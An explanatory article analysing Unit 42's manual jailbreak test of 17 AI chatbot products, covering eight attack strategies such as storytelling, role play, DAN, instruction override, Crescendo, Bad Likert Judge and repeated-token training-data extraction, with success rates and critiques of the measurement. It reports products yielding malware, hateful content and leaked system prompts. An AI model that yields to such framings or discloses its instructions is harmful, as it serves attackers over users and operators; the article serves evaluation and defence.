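# Unit 42's test of jailbreaks on 17 generative AI web products

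## How the test of November 2024 was designed

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how easily users can get popular AI chatbots and writing tools to produce output that their makers forbid. Its researchers tried eight types of attack by hand on 17 products, and at least one attack worked on each product. The results are as of 10 November 2024 and were published in February 2025 in *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*.

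A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to text. Most people use one through a product, which is a website or app that a company builds around the model. The company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's input and that the user normally does not see. It may also add a content filter, a separate classifier that checks the user's input or the model's output and can block either. Developers can connect their own programs to a model through an application programming interface (API), without using the consumer website.

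A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful or confidential output. Some guardrails are part of the model, whose developer trained it to refuse certain requests, which is usually called alignment. Others, such as content filters, work outside the model. A jailbreak is input written to get past either kind. For example, a chatbot that refuses a direct request for malicious software has been jailbroken if it supplies working code when the same request is put inside a short story. A single-turn jailbreak uses one message, and a multi-turn jailbreak uses several in one conversation.

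Content filters outside the model can make jailbreaks much less successful. For *Bad Likert Judge*, an article about one particular jailbreak, Unit 42 attacked six models with content filters off and then again with every available filter at its strongest setting. The article reports that the filters lowered the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. The figure cannot be in percentage points, because no model's rate was above 87.6% without filters, so it is presumably a relative drop. In a separate comparison of guardrails, Unit 42 found that output filters may not reliably catch harmful responses when a model's own alignment fails.

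### Why Unit 42 tested products

According to Unit 42, most earlier evaluations had tested a particular model and had looked either at harmful content alone or at one specific kind of leak. Its researchers wanted to know what users of finished products could encounter. They hypothesized that the products would have robust safety measures on top of the model's own alignment, which was reasonable to expect because the companies behind them control both the system prompt and the filters.

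Testing products was unusual, but *MasterKey*, a paper from 2023, had already covered four, including ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard.

Gao, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little was known about how moderation works for the people who use real products. Their conference paper, *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, covers the moderation policies of 14 online AI tools.

Later research confirms that a product and the model inside it can behave differently. In the broadest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the website and through the closest matching API. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average,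 and repeated runs agreed 2.1 points more often. All seven systems scored lower on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, although scores on some individual benchmarks were higher on the website.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests. For the five systems where this was possible, the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Other parts of the product may explain the gap, or the companies may have served slightly different models through the website and the API, which the group could not rule out. Six of the nine benchmarks measure general ability, so the 3.4-point figure is weak evidence of how often a product refuses a harmful request.

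*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the audit that comes closest to that question. In October 2025 they put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the website and the API, and compared the replies in pairs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the website's reply as more restrictive in 18% of pairs for each chatbot, and the API's reply as more restrictive in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. Unit 42 had expected a difference in this direction, but the human annotators found a much smaller one. For Gemini, they rated the website's reply as more restrictive in 6 pairs and the API's in 4. For ChatGPT, the counts were 3 and 1.

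*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API on 401 questions about social bias and safety. With web search off, the website was 2.6 to 2.8 points less accurate than the API. With search on, the website was more accurate on the safety questions, at 84.4% compared with 80.6% for the API.

In more personal conversations the direction depends on the model:

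- Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with a simulated user who held strange or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran the other way.
- Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found four chatbots generally more inclined to side with the user on their websites. DeepSeek was a sharp exception on one measure: it sided with both parties to the same moral conflict in 43% of cases on the website and 82.3% through the API.
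- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four models one account of an injury after a quarrel. Through the API none of them asked whether the user was safe in any of 30 replies. In the text interface Gemini asked in 28 replies, Claude in 23, GPT in 4 and Grok in none. The API runs used different versions of the models, so the interface may not be the whole cause.
- *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports gaps of more than 20 points in both directions in how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim.

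None of these audits used jailbreaks. They support the decision to test products directly, since API results may not carry over, but they give no general reason to think that products are safer than APIs. Unit 42 did not settle this either, because it did not send the same prompts to the same models through an API. When a product resisted an attack, the researchers could not tell from the browser whether the model was well trained or a good filter was protecting a weak one. The test therefore measured how well whole products resisted jailbreaks, but not how much protection they added to the underlying models.

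### The 17 products

Unit 42 took its sample from the Top 50 GenAI Web Products, a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and focused on text generators and chatbots. Unit 42 does not say in its article which edition it used, but the third was current in November 2024. Moore (2024) published that edition on 21 August in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, and the firm replaced it in March 2025.

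That edition ranked websites by unique monthly visits. ChatGPT came first by a large margin, the search engine Perplexity was third, the assistant Claude fourth and the music generator Suno fifth. Three products from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, ranked lower: the education platform Gauth, the bot builder Coze and the assistant Doubao. Of the companies on the web list, 52% made tools for generating or editing content, including images, video, music and speech, so much of the list was outside the scope of a test about text. Unit 42 did not name the 17 products it tested, so a product on the list was not necessarily one of them.

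The researchers used each product's default model, to match what a typical user would get. Someone who switched to another model might have had different results. Unit 42 does not report which models the products ran on. Several products may have shared one, which would make the 17 results less independent than they look. The pooled success rates give every product equal weight, regardless of how many visitors it had.

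The results describe the products as they were in November 2024, and the products may behave differently now. When Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

### Eight goals and eight strategies

A goal, in this study, is a kind of forbidden output that the testers tried to obtain. Five of the eight concern harmful content:

- text that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it
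- code or instructions for malware
- hateful content, which covers anything discriminatory or offensive
- information on building indiscriminate weapons, those that threaten public safety
- instructions or advice for criminal activity

The other three concern confidential information: the system prompt, the data used to train the model, and personal data such as home addresses.

The list differs a little from the one in Unit 42's article on Bad Likert Judge, which also included harassment and sexual content. In that article's tests, four of the six models produced harassment in 20% to 60% of cases when the researchers simply asked for it, so leaving it out of the product test may have removed one of the easier targets.

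Six of the eight strategies, or types of jailbreak, are single-turn. DAN, short for "do anything now", has the model adopt a persona with no restrictions. Role play gives the model some other character, such as an unethical scientist, for whom harmful content would seem natural. Storytelling places the request inside a piece of fiction. Payload smuggling hides the harmful part of a message with encodings, special characters or unusual formatting. Instruction override is a direct command to disregard earlier instructions and disclose restricted information. The repeated-token strategy makes the model repeat a word or character many times, after which it may begin to output text memorised in training.

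The two multi-turn strategies work more gradually. Crescendo starts with a harmless question and escalates step by step, building on the model's replies. Bad Likert Judge asks the model to score texts for harmfulness on a Likert scale, a graded scale common in questionnaires, and then asks it to write an example for each score.

Several of these strategies were old for the field. For background, Unit 42 refers readers to a post by Fu, Lu and other Palo Alto Networks staff in *GenAI Security Technical Blog Series 2/6*. They trace instruction override to September 2022, when users hijacked a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, and to a research paper that November. They credit the repeated-token attack to Google researchers, who used it to extract gigabytes of training data from several models. They also already list Crescendo as a known jailbreak.

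DAN came from online communities. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) cites Shen and colleagues (2023) for the method, but they mainly collected jailbreak prompts. According to *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), they gathered 666 over six months from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites.

Unit 42 describes all eight strategies as well known and extensively explored in earlier research, but this seems wrong for Bad Likert Judge. Unit 42 invented that technique, and Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* dates its publication to 30 December 2024, seven weeks after the date of the test results. The companies behind the 17 products therefore had no public description of it to prepare for. Half of the multi-turn attempts tested resistance to this new attack, while the single-turn attempts mostly used familiar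 ones.

Unit 42 acknowledges that the selection was uneven in another way. Its researchers took a broad range of single-turn strategies from the literature but only the two multi-turn strategies they had observed to be most effective. Comparing the two groups' averages therefore means comparing the best multi-turn strategies with a broad range of single-turn ones.

### Counting and judging the attempts

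The researchers worked by hand because they could use the products only through web pages, where automated jailbreak tools are hard to run at scale. Lipphardt and colleagues met the same obstacle in 2025, when they tried to automate a browser, failed, and typed in their prompts themselves. By 2026 the problem had become more manageable. Klem and Peters built a browser program that collected 36,000 of their 57,000 responses from chatbot websites, by a count based on their study's design.

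For each strategy, Unit 42 wrote five prompts and replayed each one five times, for a total of 25 attempts per strategy on each product. Replaying is sensible because chatbots do not always answer the same prompt the same way. Encarnación and colleagues ran each of their prompts three times and got inconsistent answers for up to 21% of them. But each strategy's result for a given goal is based on only five wordings, since replaying a prompt does not test a different attack.

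Unit 42 multiplies the 25 attempts by the number of products and strategies, which gives 2,550 single-turn and 850 multi-turn attempts. It does not say clearly whether these totals are for the whole study or for each goal, but the published percentages suggest they are for each goal. For example, the multi-turn success rate for system prompts was 0.24%, which is 2 successes in 850 attempts. If the 850 attempts had been split across eight goals, each goal would have had about 106, and a single success would have been 0.94%. The table below shows the totals on the assumption that the figures are per goal. Its last column is a calculation that Unit 42 does not publish.

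| Type of jailbreak | Strategies | Attempts per goal | Attempts for all eight goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 6 | 17 × 6 × 25 = 2,550 | 20,400 |
| Multi-turn | 2 | 17 × 2 × 25 = 850 | 6,800 |
| Both | 8 | 3,400 | 27,200 |

Unit 42 made 27,200 attempts, 1,600 on each product. At one minute each, this manual work would take about 450 hours, and the multi-turn attempts needed at least two messages each. Unit 42 does not report how many people took part or how long they needed.

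The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

An attempt succeeds if the model provides the restricted output the tester asked for. Unit 42 calculates the success rate for each goal by pooling the attempts across products and strategies.

The measured success rate depends heavily on who or what decides that an attempt succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks written in less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies against a set of scoring instructions. Unit 42's researchers read the replies themselves, which should avoid the crudest errors of keyword matching. But they published no scoring guide and do not mention a second reader, so borderline replies, such as a vague outline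 of a crime, could have been counted as either successes or failures.

The test also had no baseline of plain requests for the same forbidden output without a jailbreak. Unit 42 had included one in its work on Bad Likert Judge, where most models almost always refused plain requests but one often complied. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), 11.08% of replies across the tested systems were unsafe without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one, so the baseline rate was more than half the rate under attack. Three systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Without a baseline, Unit 42's success rates measure how often a product gave forbidden output after a jailbreak, but not how often it would have done so in response to a plain request.

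## How often the products gave harmful content

The multi-turn jailbreaks obtained harmful content in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts, depending on the goal, and the single-turn jailbreaks did so in 20.7% to 28.3%. Both types succeeded least often on criminal activity and most often on malware. Unit 42 puts the average gap between the two types at about 20 percentage points. One of its key findings is that multi-turn jailbreaks generally work better for this kind of content, but the rates for the individual strategies give that finding little support.

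### Results by strategy

Storytelling was the most successful of the eight strategies and role play came second, although both use a single message.

| Strategy | Type | Success rate on the five harm goals |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Single-turn | 52.1% to 73.9% |
| Role play | Single-turn | 48.5% to 69.9% |
| Bad Likert Judge | Multi-turn | 45.9% on average, 56.7% for malware |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 43.2% on average, 52.5% for malware |
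| DAN | Single-turn | 7.5% to 9.2% |
| Repeated token | Single-turn | 0% |

Unit 42 tried each strategy 425 times per goal, 25 times on each product, and nearly all the published rates match a whole number of successes out of 425. For malware, Bad Likert Judge succeeded 241 times and Crescendo 223 times, for a combined 464 successes in 850 attempts, or 54.6%. The exception is storytelling's 52.1%, which doesn't match any whole number of successes and is probably a mistake for 52.0% or 52.2%.

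Storytelling succeeded in 73.9% of attempts to obtain malware, or 314 times. Each product could account for at most 25 of these successes, so at least 13 of the 17 products supplied malicious code or instructions in response to a story. By the same calculation, storytelling worked on at least nine products for each other harm goal.

Unit 42 does not state the rates for payload smuggling and instruction override on the harm goals. Its totals imply that the two averaged at most about 8% on criminal activity and between 8% and 20% on malware.

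Unit 42 describes DAN's low rate as a significant decrease and thinks developers have trained newer models to resist known attacks. That is plausible, since DAN prompts had circulated online for a long time and are easier to recognise than stories, which can take any form. But the article gives no earlier rate for DAN on the same products, so the size of the decrease is unknown.

### Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks compared

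The single-turn average combines two strategies that worked about half the time or more with four that usually failed. One of those four, the repeated-token strategy, is mainly used to extract training data, so there was little reason to expect it to produce malware or hate speech. Excluding it raises the single-turn rates to between 24.8% and 34.0%, still below the multi-turn rates.

The order reverses if only the two best strategies in each group are compared. The lowest rates for storytelling (52.1%) and role play (48.5%) are both higher than the averages for Bad Likert Judge (45.9%) and Crescendo (43.2%). For malware, storytelling reached 73.9%, against 56.7% and 52.5% for the multi-turn strategies. Given the published averages, the pooled multi-turn rate can't have exceeded about 50% on any goal except malware, so storytelling beat it on all five goals.

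This comparison is also biased, because it picks the most successful single-turn strategies after seeing the results, whereas Unit 42 chose its two multi-turn strategies in advance. Unit 42 warns that its choice of multi-turn strategies may bias its results. The article's summary and conclusion repeat the finding without this warning, although the conclusion adds that storytelling and role play still work well.

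A multi-turn attempt also takes more effort. In its article on Bad Likert Judge, Unit 42 reports that one or two follow-up requests often made the output more harmful. Unit 42 does not state how many messages the testers allowed themselves on the 17 products.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such allowances matter. It compared five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, under their original settings with up to 50 exchanges and under a common limit of 10. On GPT-5, the limit cut one attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% but left Crescendo's almost unchanged at about 24%. The choice of judge had an even larger effect. When three automated judges had to agree on a success, one attack's rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Crescendo ranked fourth of the five on GPT-4o under the original settings, but first when all the attacks had the same limits and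 the same three judges.

Bad Likert Judge's 2.7-point lead over Crescendo on the products means very little given shifts of that size. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be about 3 points.

The attempts were not independent, because five replays of one prompt on one product tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that treating such repeats as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

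effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m the number of replays per prompt, and ρ the correlation between replays. With five replays and an assumed correlation of 0.5, 425 attempts carry about as much information as 142 independent ones. Storytelling's 17-point lead over Bad Likert Judge on malware would exceed the margin of error even if replays always gave the same result, which would make the margin about 14 points. But the correction doesn't account for the small number of prompts. Each strategy had only five, so one or two very good stories could account for much of storytelling's success, and Unit 42 gives no rates by prompt.

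Multi-turn jailbreaks may still be stronger in general. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful intents and found that the multi-turn attacks exposed more failures. However, one automated generator produced all its single-turn prompts, so this result also depends on which single-turn attack is used for comparison.

### Showing a failure and measuring its frequency

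Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when two attack success rates are comparable. The authors, all at Microsoft, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite meaning only once the testers have settled what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes, and under what conditions. A sound comparison then has two requirements:

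- Conceptual coherence: the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial that set three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another would fail here, however many patients it had.
- Measurement validity: each success rate must be an accurate measurement of its own probability.

Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The attacker could draw 392 replies to each request and keep the most promising one when using the study's own jailbreak, but got only one reply when using the rival. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

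Unit 42 avoids this mistake by counting every attempt in its success rates. It tested storytelling and role play on the same products and goals, with the same number of attempts, so their rates can be compared. The single-turn and multi-turn averages are harder to interpret. An attacker who wanted malware would not divide their effort equally among six strategies, one of them meant for another purpose, so the single-turn average does not estimate the risk from any realistic attacker.

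The results for individual products do have the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. Unit 42 published them only as a table of ticks and crosses, with separate entries for single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. If a tick means at least one success, then for each goal it took only one success in 150 single-turn attempts, or one in 50 multi-turn attempts, to produce a tick. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, a tick would appear 78% of the time for single-turn jailbreaks and 39% for multi-turn ones. A product that failed once would get the same tick as a product that failed every time, so the table cannot be used to rank the products by safety.

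Chouldechova and colleagues do not criticize all adversarial testing. Some tests serve as an "existence proof", showing that a failure can happen without measuring how often. The finding that all 17 products could be jailbroken is of this kind. It is much stronger than the comparison of strategies because it requires only one genuine failure per product, not a representative sample of prompts or a fair comparison between attacks.

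Manual testing on the websites suits that purpose well because it finds failures that users could encounter, whatever combination of model, system prompt and filter produced them. The audience is large, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, according to Wang and colleagues. Testing on the websites also avoids an assumption that Unit 42 had to make when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In that test, it attacked an open-source distilled model (a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one) and had to assume that the web versions would respond in the same way.

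Showing that a product gave harmful content even once depends on reading the replies correctly. Each product faced 1,000 attempts to obtain it. If the testers wrongly counted 1% of failed attempts as successes, a product that never gave harmful content would still show about ten successes. The overall success rates are too high for such errors to explain the results for most of the products. They remain a possible explanation for the most resistant products, because Unit 42 published neither those products' success rates nor the harmful replies.

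### The missing baseline

Without a baseline of plain requests, a test can't show whether a jailbreak bypassed a guardrail or the product had no guardrail to begin with. In Unit 42's study of Bad Likert Judge, only one model often complied with plain requests. It did so in 59.4% of cases, compared with 87.6% under the jailbreak. The second figure alone would overstate the jailbreak's effect, because the model would have complied in most of those cases without it.

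That model was an exception. Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, a study of another multi-turn jailbreak, reported an average over eight models of 5.8% for plain requests and 64.6% with the attack. If the 17 products resembled those models, a baseline would change the main results only a little. DAN's low rate also suggests this, since a product that freely answered plain requests would probably have answered many DAN prompts too. But this evidence is weak, because a filter might block DAN's familiar wording and let a plain request through.

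A baseline also reveals requests that were never really forbidden, and Unit 42 used one for this purpose in the Deceptive Delight study. Chouldechova and colleagues found such requests in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful ones. Of the ten meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. Unit 42 did not publish its requests for harmful content, so outsiders cannot make the same check.

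Ideally, a test gives the plain requests as many tries as the jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model from Meta, which at first refused or gave nothing useful for all of them. After 100 tries at each request, their grading model counted at least one reply as successful for 50% of the requests, or 42% by an informal check by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each of the 160 requests 50 times on a Llama 2 model, with the randomness of its output turned up, and got at least one success for 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

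Sending each of the 17 products 25 plain requests per harm goal would have added 2,125 attempts and increased the manual work by about 8%.

### What counted as a success

Unit 42 defined the harm goals in its product test broadly. Its two studies of models had stricter published rules. For Bad Likert Judge, Unit 42 used a three-point scale that separates relevant but vague replies from those with very specific information or detailed steps. It also checked its automated judge against human scores and found an accuracy of 0.85. In the Deceptive Delight study, a success required at least 3 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality, meaning relevance and detail. The article on the 17 products sets no such threshold.

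Studies in this field often don't state their criteria for harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, and two evaluators gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable. A human reader found little difference between the models.

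An error in judging does the most damage when it affects one attack more than another. Chouldechova and colleagues express this with a formula:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors raise the measured failure rate to 60% for one system and lower it to 46% for the other.

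Storytelling is the strategy most vulnerable to this kind of error, because a story can describe a crime without giving usable instructions. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested uses a science-fiction scenario. Its success rate was 66% when a program looked for refusal phrases, 37% when a language model graded the replies, and 0% when a trained classifier did. A lenient reader could have inflated the results for storytelling. But to erase storytelling's lead over Bad Likert Judge on malware, the testers would have had to count about 40% of the failed stories as successes while making no mistakes on the other strategy.

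Errors on that scale are conceivable only if the testers counted almost any reply that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 replies in which the model had not refused, and human labelers marked only 73 as successful.

A second reader would have shown how often the judgments were open to dispute. Researchers usually report agreement between readers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For another set of 400 replies, Mu cites agreement of 0.823 among three annotators. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies for harmfulness, and their agreement was 0.799 overall but only 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies. They disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, which would not affect a count of successes.

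Raters can agree much less about offensive content. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, reports an average agreement score of 0.31 on whether a reply was harmful or safe. The raters disagreed on 27% of 525 cases. Unit 42's figures for hateful content are therefore probably less reliable than those for malware, where a reader can at least see whether the reply contains code.

The readers' expertise also matters. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Security researchers are better qualified to assess malware than instructions for a weapon.

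A reply can also comply with a request without being able to cause harm. For weapons and hacking, Wan and colleagues counted a reply with steps as a success even if the steps would not work. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a reply must be accurate and have real substance. By that standard, the common method of judging replies with GPT-4 overstated success rates by 27% on average. Unit 42 does not report running any of the malicious code or checking any of the instructions. Its 73.9% is the share of storytelling attempts that produced what the researchers took to be malware or instructions for it, and how much of that would have worked is unknown.

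## Leaks of system prompts and training data

Attempts to obtain confidential information almost always failed. Of 3,400 attempts at each goal, about 44 produced a system prompt, about 10 produced training data and none produced personal data. Unit 42 published only percentages, so these counts are calculated from them.

| Goal | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Strategies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
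| System prompt | 1.6% (42 of 2,550) | 0.24% (2 of 850) | Instruction override 9.9%, Bad Likert Judge 0.5% |
| Training data | 0.4% (10 of 2,550) | 0% | Repeated token 2.4% |
| Personal data | 0% | 0% | None |

Storytelling, role play and Crescendo revealed no system prompts, although the first two were the most effective at eliciting harmful content. Instruction override worked best, succeeding in 42 of 425 attempts (9.9%), which is the relevant rate for an attacker who picks the best strategy.

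Unit 42 says that "some" products leaked their system prompts. Instruction override succeeded 42 times, and with 25 attempts per product, those successes must have come from at least two products. If only two leaked, they did so in most attempts. In Unit 42's earlier study of six models, Bad Likert Judge raised the leakage rate from 0% to 100% on one model and had no effect on the other five, so a pooled rate can be a poor guide to any single product.

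### What a leaked system prompt exposes

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator wrote in it, and Unit 42 does not report what the leaked prompts contained. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, says a leak can expose information such as passwords, internal rules, filtering criteria and user permissions. In one example, the prompt of a bank's chatbot states the daily transaction limit, which helps an attacker get around it. OWASP blames the design more than the leak, and says the bank should enforce the limit in separate software and keep passwords out of the prompt. It advises developers never to treat a system prompt as a secret, since attackers can work out many of the rules by watching how the product responds.

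Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, point out that many products run on a model that anyone can use, so the prompt may be the most valuable part of the product. A leaked prompt can also help attackers with jailbreaks. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, give the example of a prompt that allows detailed answers in an educational context, from which an attacker can learn what pretext to use.

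Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would do so for Claude to help developers and the public understand how the models work, ITPro reported. By September 2026, it was publishing the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps but not for Claude Code or Cowork, according to *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026).

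Publishing system prompts lets outsiders notice bad instructions. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok, who could view its prompts, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. After another unauthorised change in May, xAI said it was publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online.

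### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model can make up a plausible system prompt when asked for its own, and Unit 42 describes no method for confirming that a leaked prompt was genuine.

Zhang and colleagues compared replies to check whether the model had made up the prompt it revealed. Invention is less likely if several different requests produce the same text. They trained a classifier to estimate how much of the real prompt each reply contained, based on how well the replies agreed. In tests where they knew the real prompt, replies that the classifier rated at 90% or higher were correct more than 90% of the time on most models.

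Unit 42 considered it generally impossible to verify system prompts extracted from real products, because companies rarely publish them. Claude 3 was an exception, since a version of its prompt was public. The extracted text closely matched that version but lacked three sentences and had an extra one. Requests in several languages gave the same result, so Unit 42 thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in the meantime.

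Zheng and colleagues report recovering system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested, but they counted a recovery as successful if repeated attempts gave sufficiently similar replies, which can still be wrong. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 68% contained little beyond a basic identity and generic principles. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. The group also tested the models through an API, which normally omits the consumer product's system prompt, so some models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal.

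An independent copy of the system prompt is much better evidence. Zheng and colleagues compared their Grok result with the prompt xAI had published and measured a similarity in meaning of 0.89, where 1 is identical. Unit 42 doesn't report a similar check for Claude, which would have been possible if Claude was one of the 17 products, since Anthropic had begun publishing its prompts before November 2024. Nor does it report comparing the replies to its five different wordings, which it could have done for the other products. The low success rate suggests that Unit 42 did not accept every vague reply, and it rejected generic ones in its earlier study of six models.

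A system prompt that resists instruction override can still leak through other attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped all their direct attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they told models to disguise the text instead, they extracted 68% to 80% of the prompts from the largest Llama 2 model despite the filter.

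### How repetition releases memorised text

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, made the repeated-token strategy widely known in November 2023. After ChatGPT stopped repeating a word, much of its output was nonsense, but a small share matched the training data word for word. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

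Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later explained why repetition disrupts a model's output in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the first token unusually strong attention. An early layer of the network marks that token, but it cannot distinguish a long run of identical tokens from a first token, so it marks the whole run. The repeated tokens then attract abnormal attention, and the output drifts from the task. The group demonstrated this on open models such as Llama 2, not on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues suspected that memorised text comes out because repetition acts like the marker between documents in training, after which a model ignores what came before and starts a new text.

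OpenAI began blocking prompts that repeated a single token, but in January 2024 the Dropbox researchers Breitenbach and Wood showed in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) that repeated sequences of two tokens still got through. GPT-3.5 responded with part of the documentation for a programming tool, and GPT-4 with a passage from the Book of Genesis. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January and found five days later that the filter blocked the longer sequences too.

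### The leak from App14

The repeated-token strategy obtained training data in 2.4% of attempts, or 10 out of 425. All the successes came from one product, which Unit 42 calls App14. Unit 42 made 25 of these attempts on each product, so App14 must have leaked training data in about 10 of its 25, or 40%. Unit 42 does not publish this figure. It could result from two of the five prompts working on every replay.

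In Unit 42's example, App14 repeated a letter several thousand times and then produced what looked like the content of a web page, including a link. The link led to a page about strings (sequences of characters in programming) on the site MathPlanet. The researchers concluded that the page had been in the model's training data.

Nasr and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. They chose 50 by doubling the longest accidental overlap they found between news articles, which was no more than 25 tokens, excluding direct quotations. Breitenbach and Wood's evidence for GPT-3.5 was somewhat weaker. They matched four sentences totalling 112 tokens, but the longest match was 43 tokens.

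Searching for the text online, as Unit 42 did, is a reasonable method. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine and found 150 of them online, while their own collection contained only 70. But Unit 42 does not report how many consecutive words matched. Many programming tutorials use similar wording, so a model could have invented a short explanation of strings that resembled the page. The working link makes this less likely, although a model might guess a simple address. Nasr and colleagues relied on links containing random characters, which are nearly impossible to guess.

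Web search is harder to rule out. Unit 42 does not say whether App14 could search the web, and a product with that feature could have fetched the page during the conversation. In describing its screenshot, Unit 42 mentions instructions for printing a letter thousands of times in Python and other languages. The testers had asked for something similar, so a search might well have found the page. But the text appeared only after thousands of repetitions, as in the original attack, which makes memorisation the more likely explanation. Repeating the test with web search off would have given much stronger evidence.

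The absence of personal data in App14's ten leaks is weak evidence that the app doesn't leak it. In the ChatGPT study, 16.9% of the outputs that Nasr and colleagues checked contained memorised personal data. If each of App14's leaks had the same independent chance of containing some, there would still be about a 16% chance that none of the ten did.

### Whether the protections were robust

Unit 42 concludes from the near-zero rates that current models have "robust protections against data leakage attacks". Most of the attempts used strategies meant for other purposes, such as DAN and storytelling. The main evidence on training data is the 425 attempts that used the repeated-token attack, which had been public for a year by then.

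Sixteen products resisted all 25 of these attempts, but 25 attempts can easily miss a rare failure. A product that leaked 11% of the time would still pass 25 independent attempts about 5% of the time, and replays of the same prompt are not independent. The choice of word also matters. Nasr and colleagues found that some words produced memorised text over 100 times more often than others, and Unit 42 used only five prompts.

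A product can also block the attack while its model still contains the memorised text. OpenAI's first filter did this, which is why Breitenbach and Wood could get around it. Yona and colleagues built an attack that needs no exact repetition and would evade such filters, though they proposed a correction to the model itself. Unit 42 suggests that products with older or private models may still be at risk, and Breitenbach and Wood similarly warn that companies hosting their own models need their own defences.

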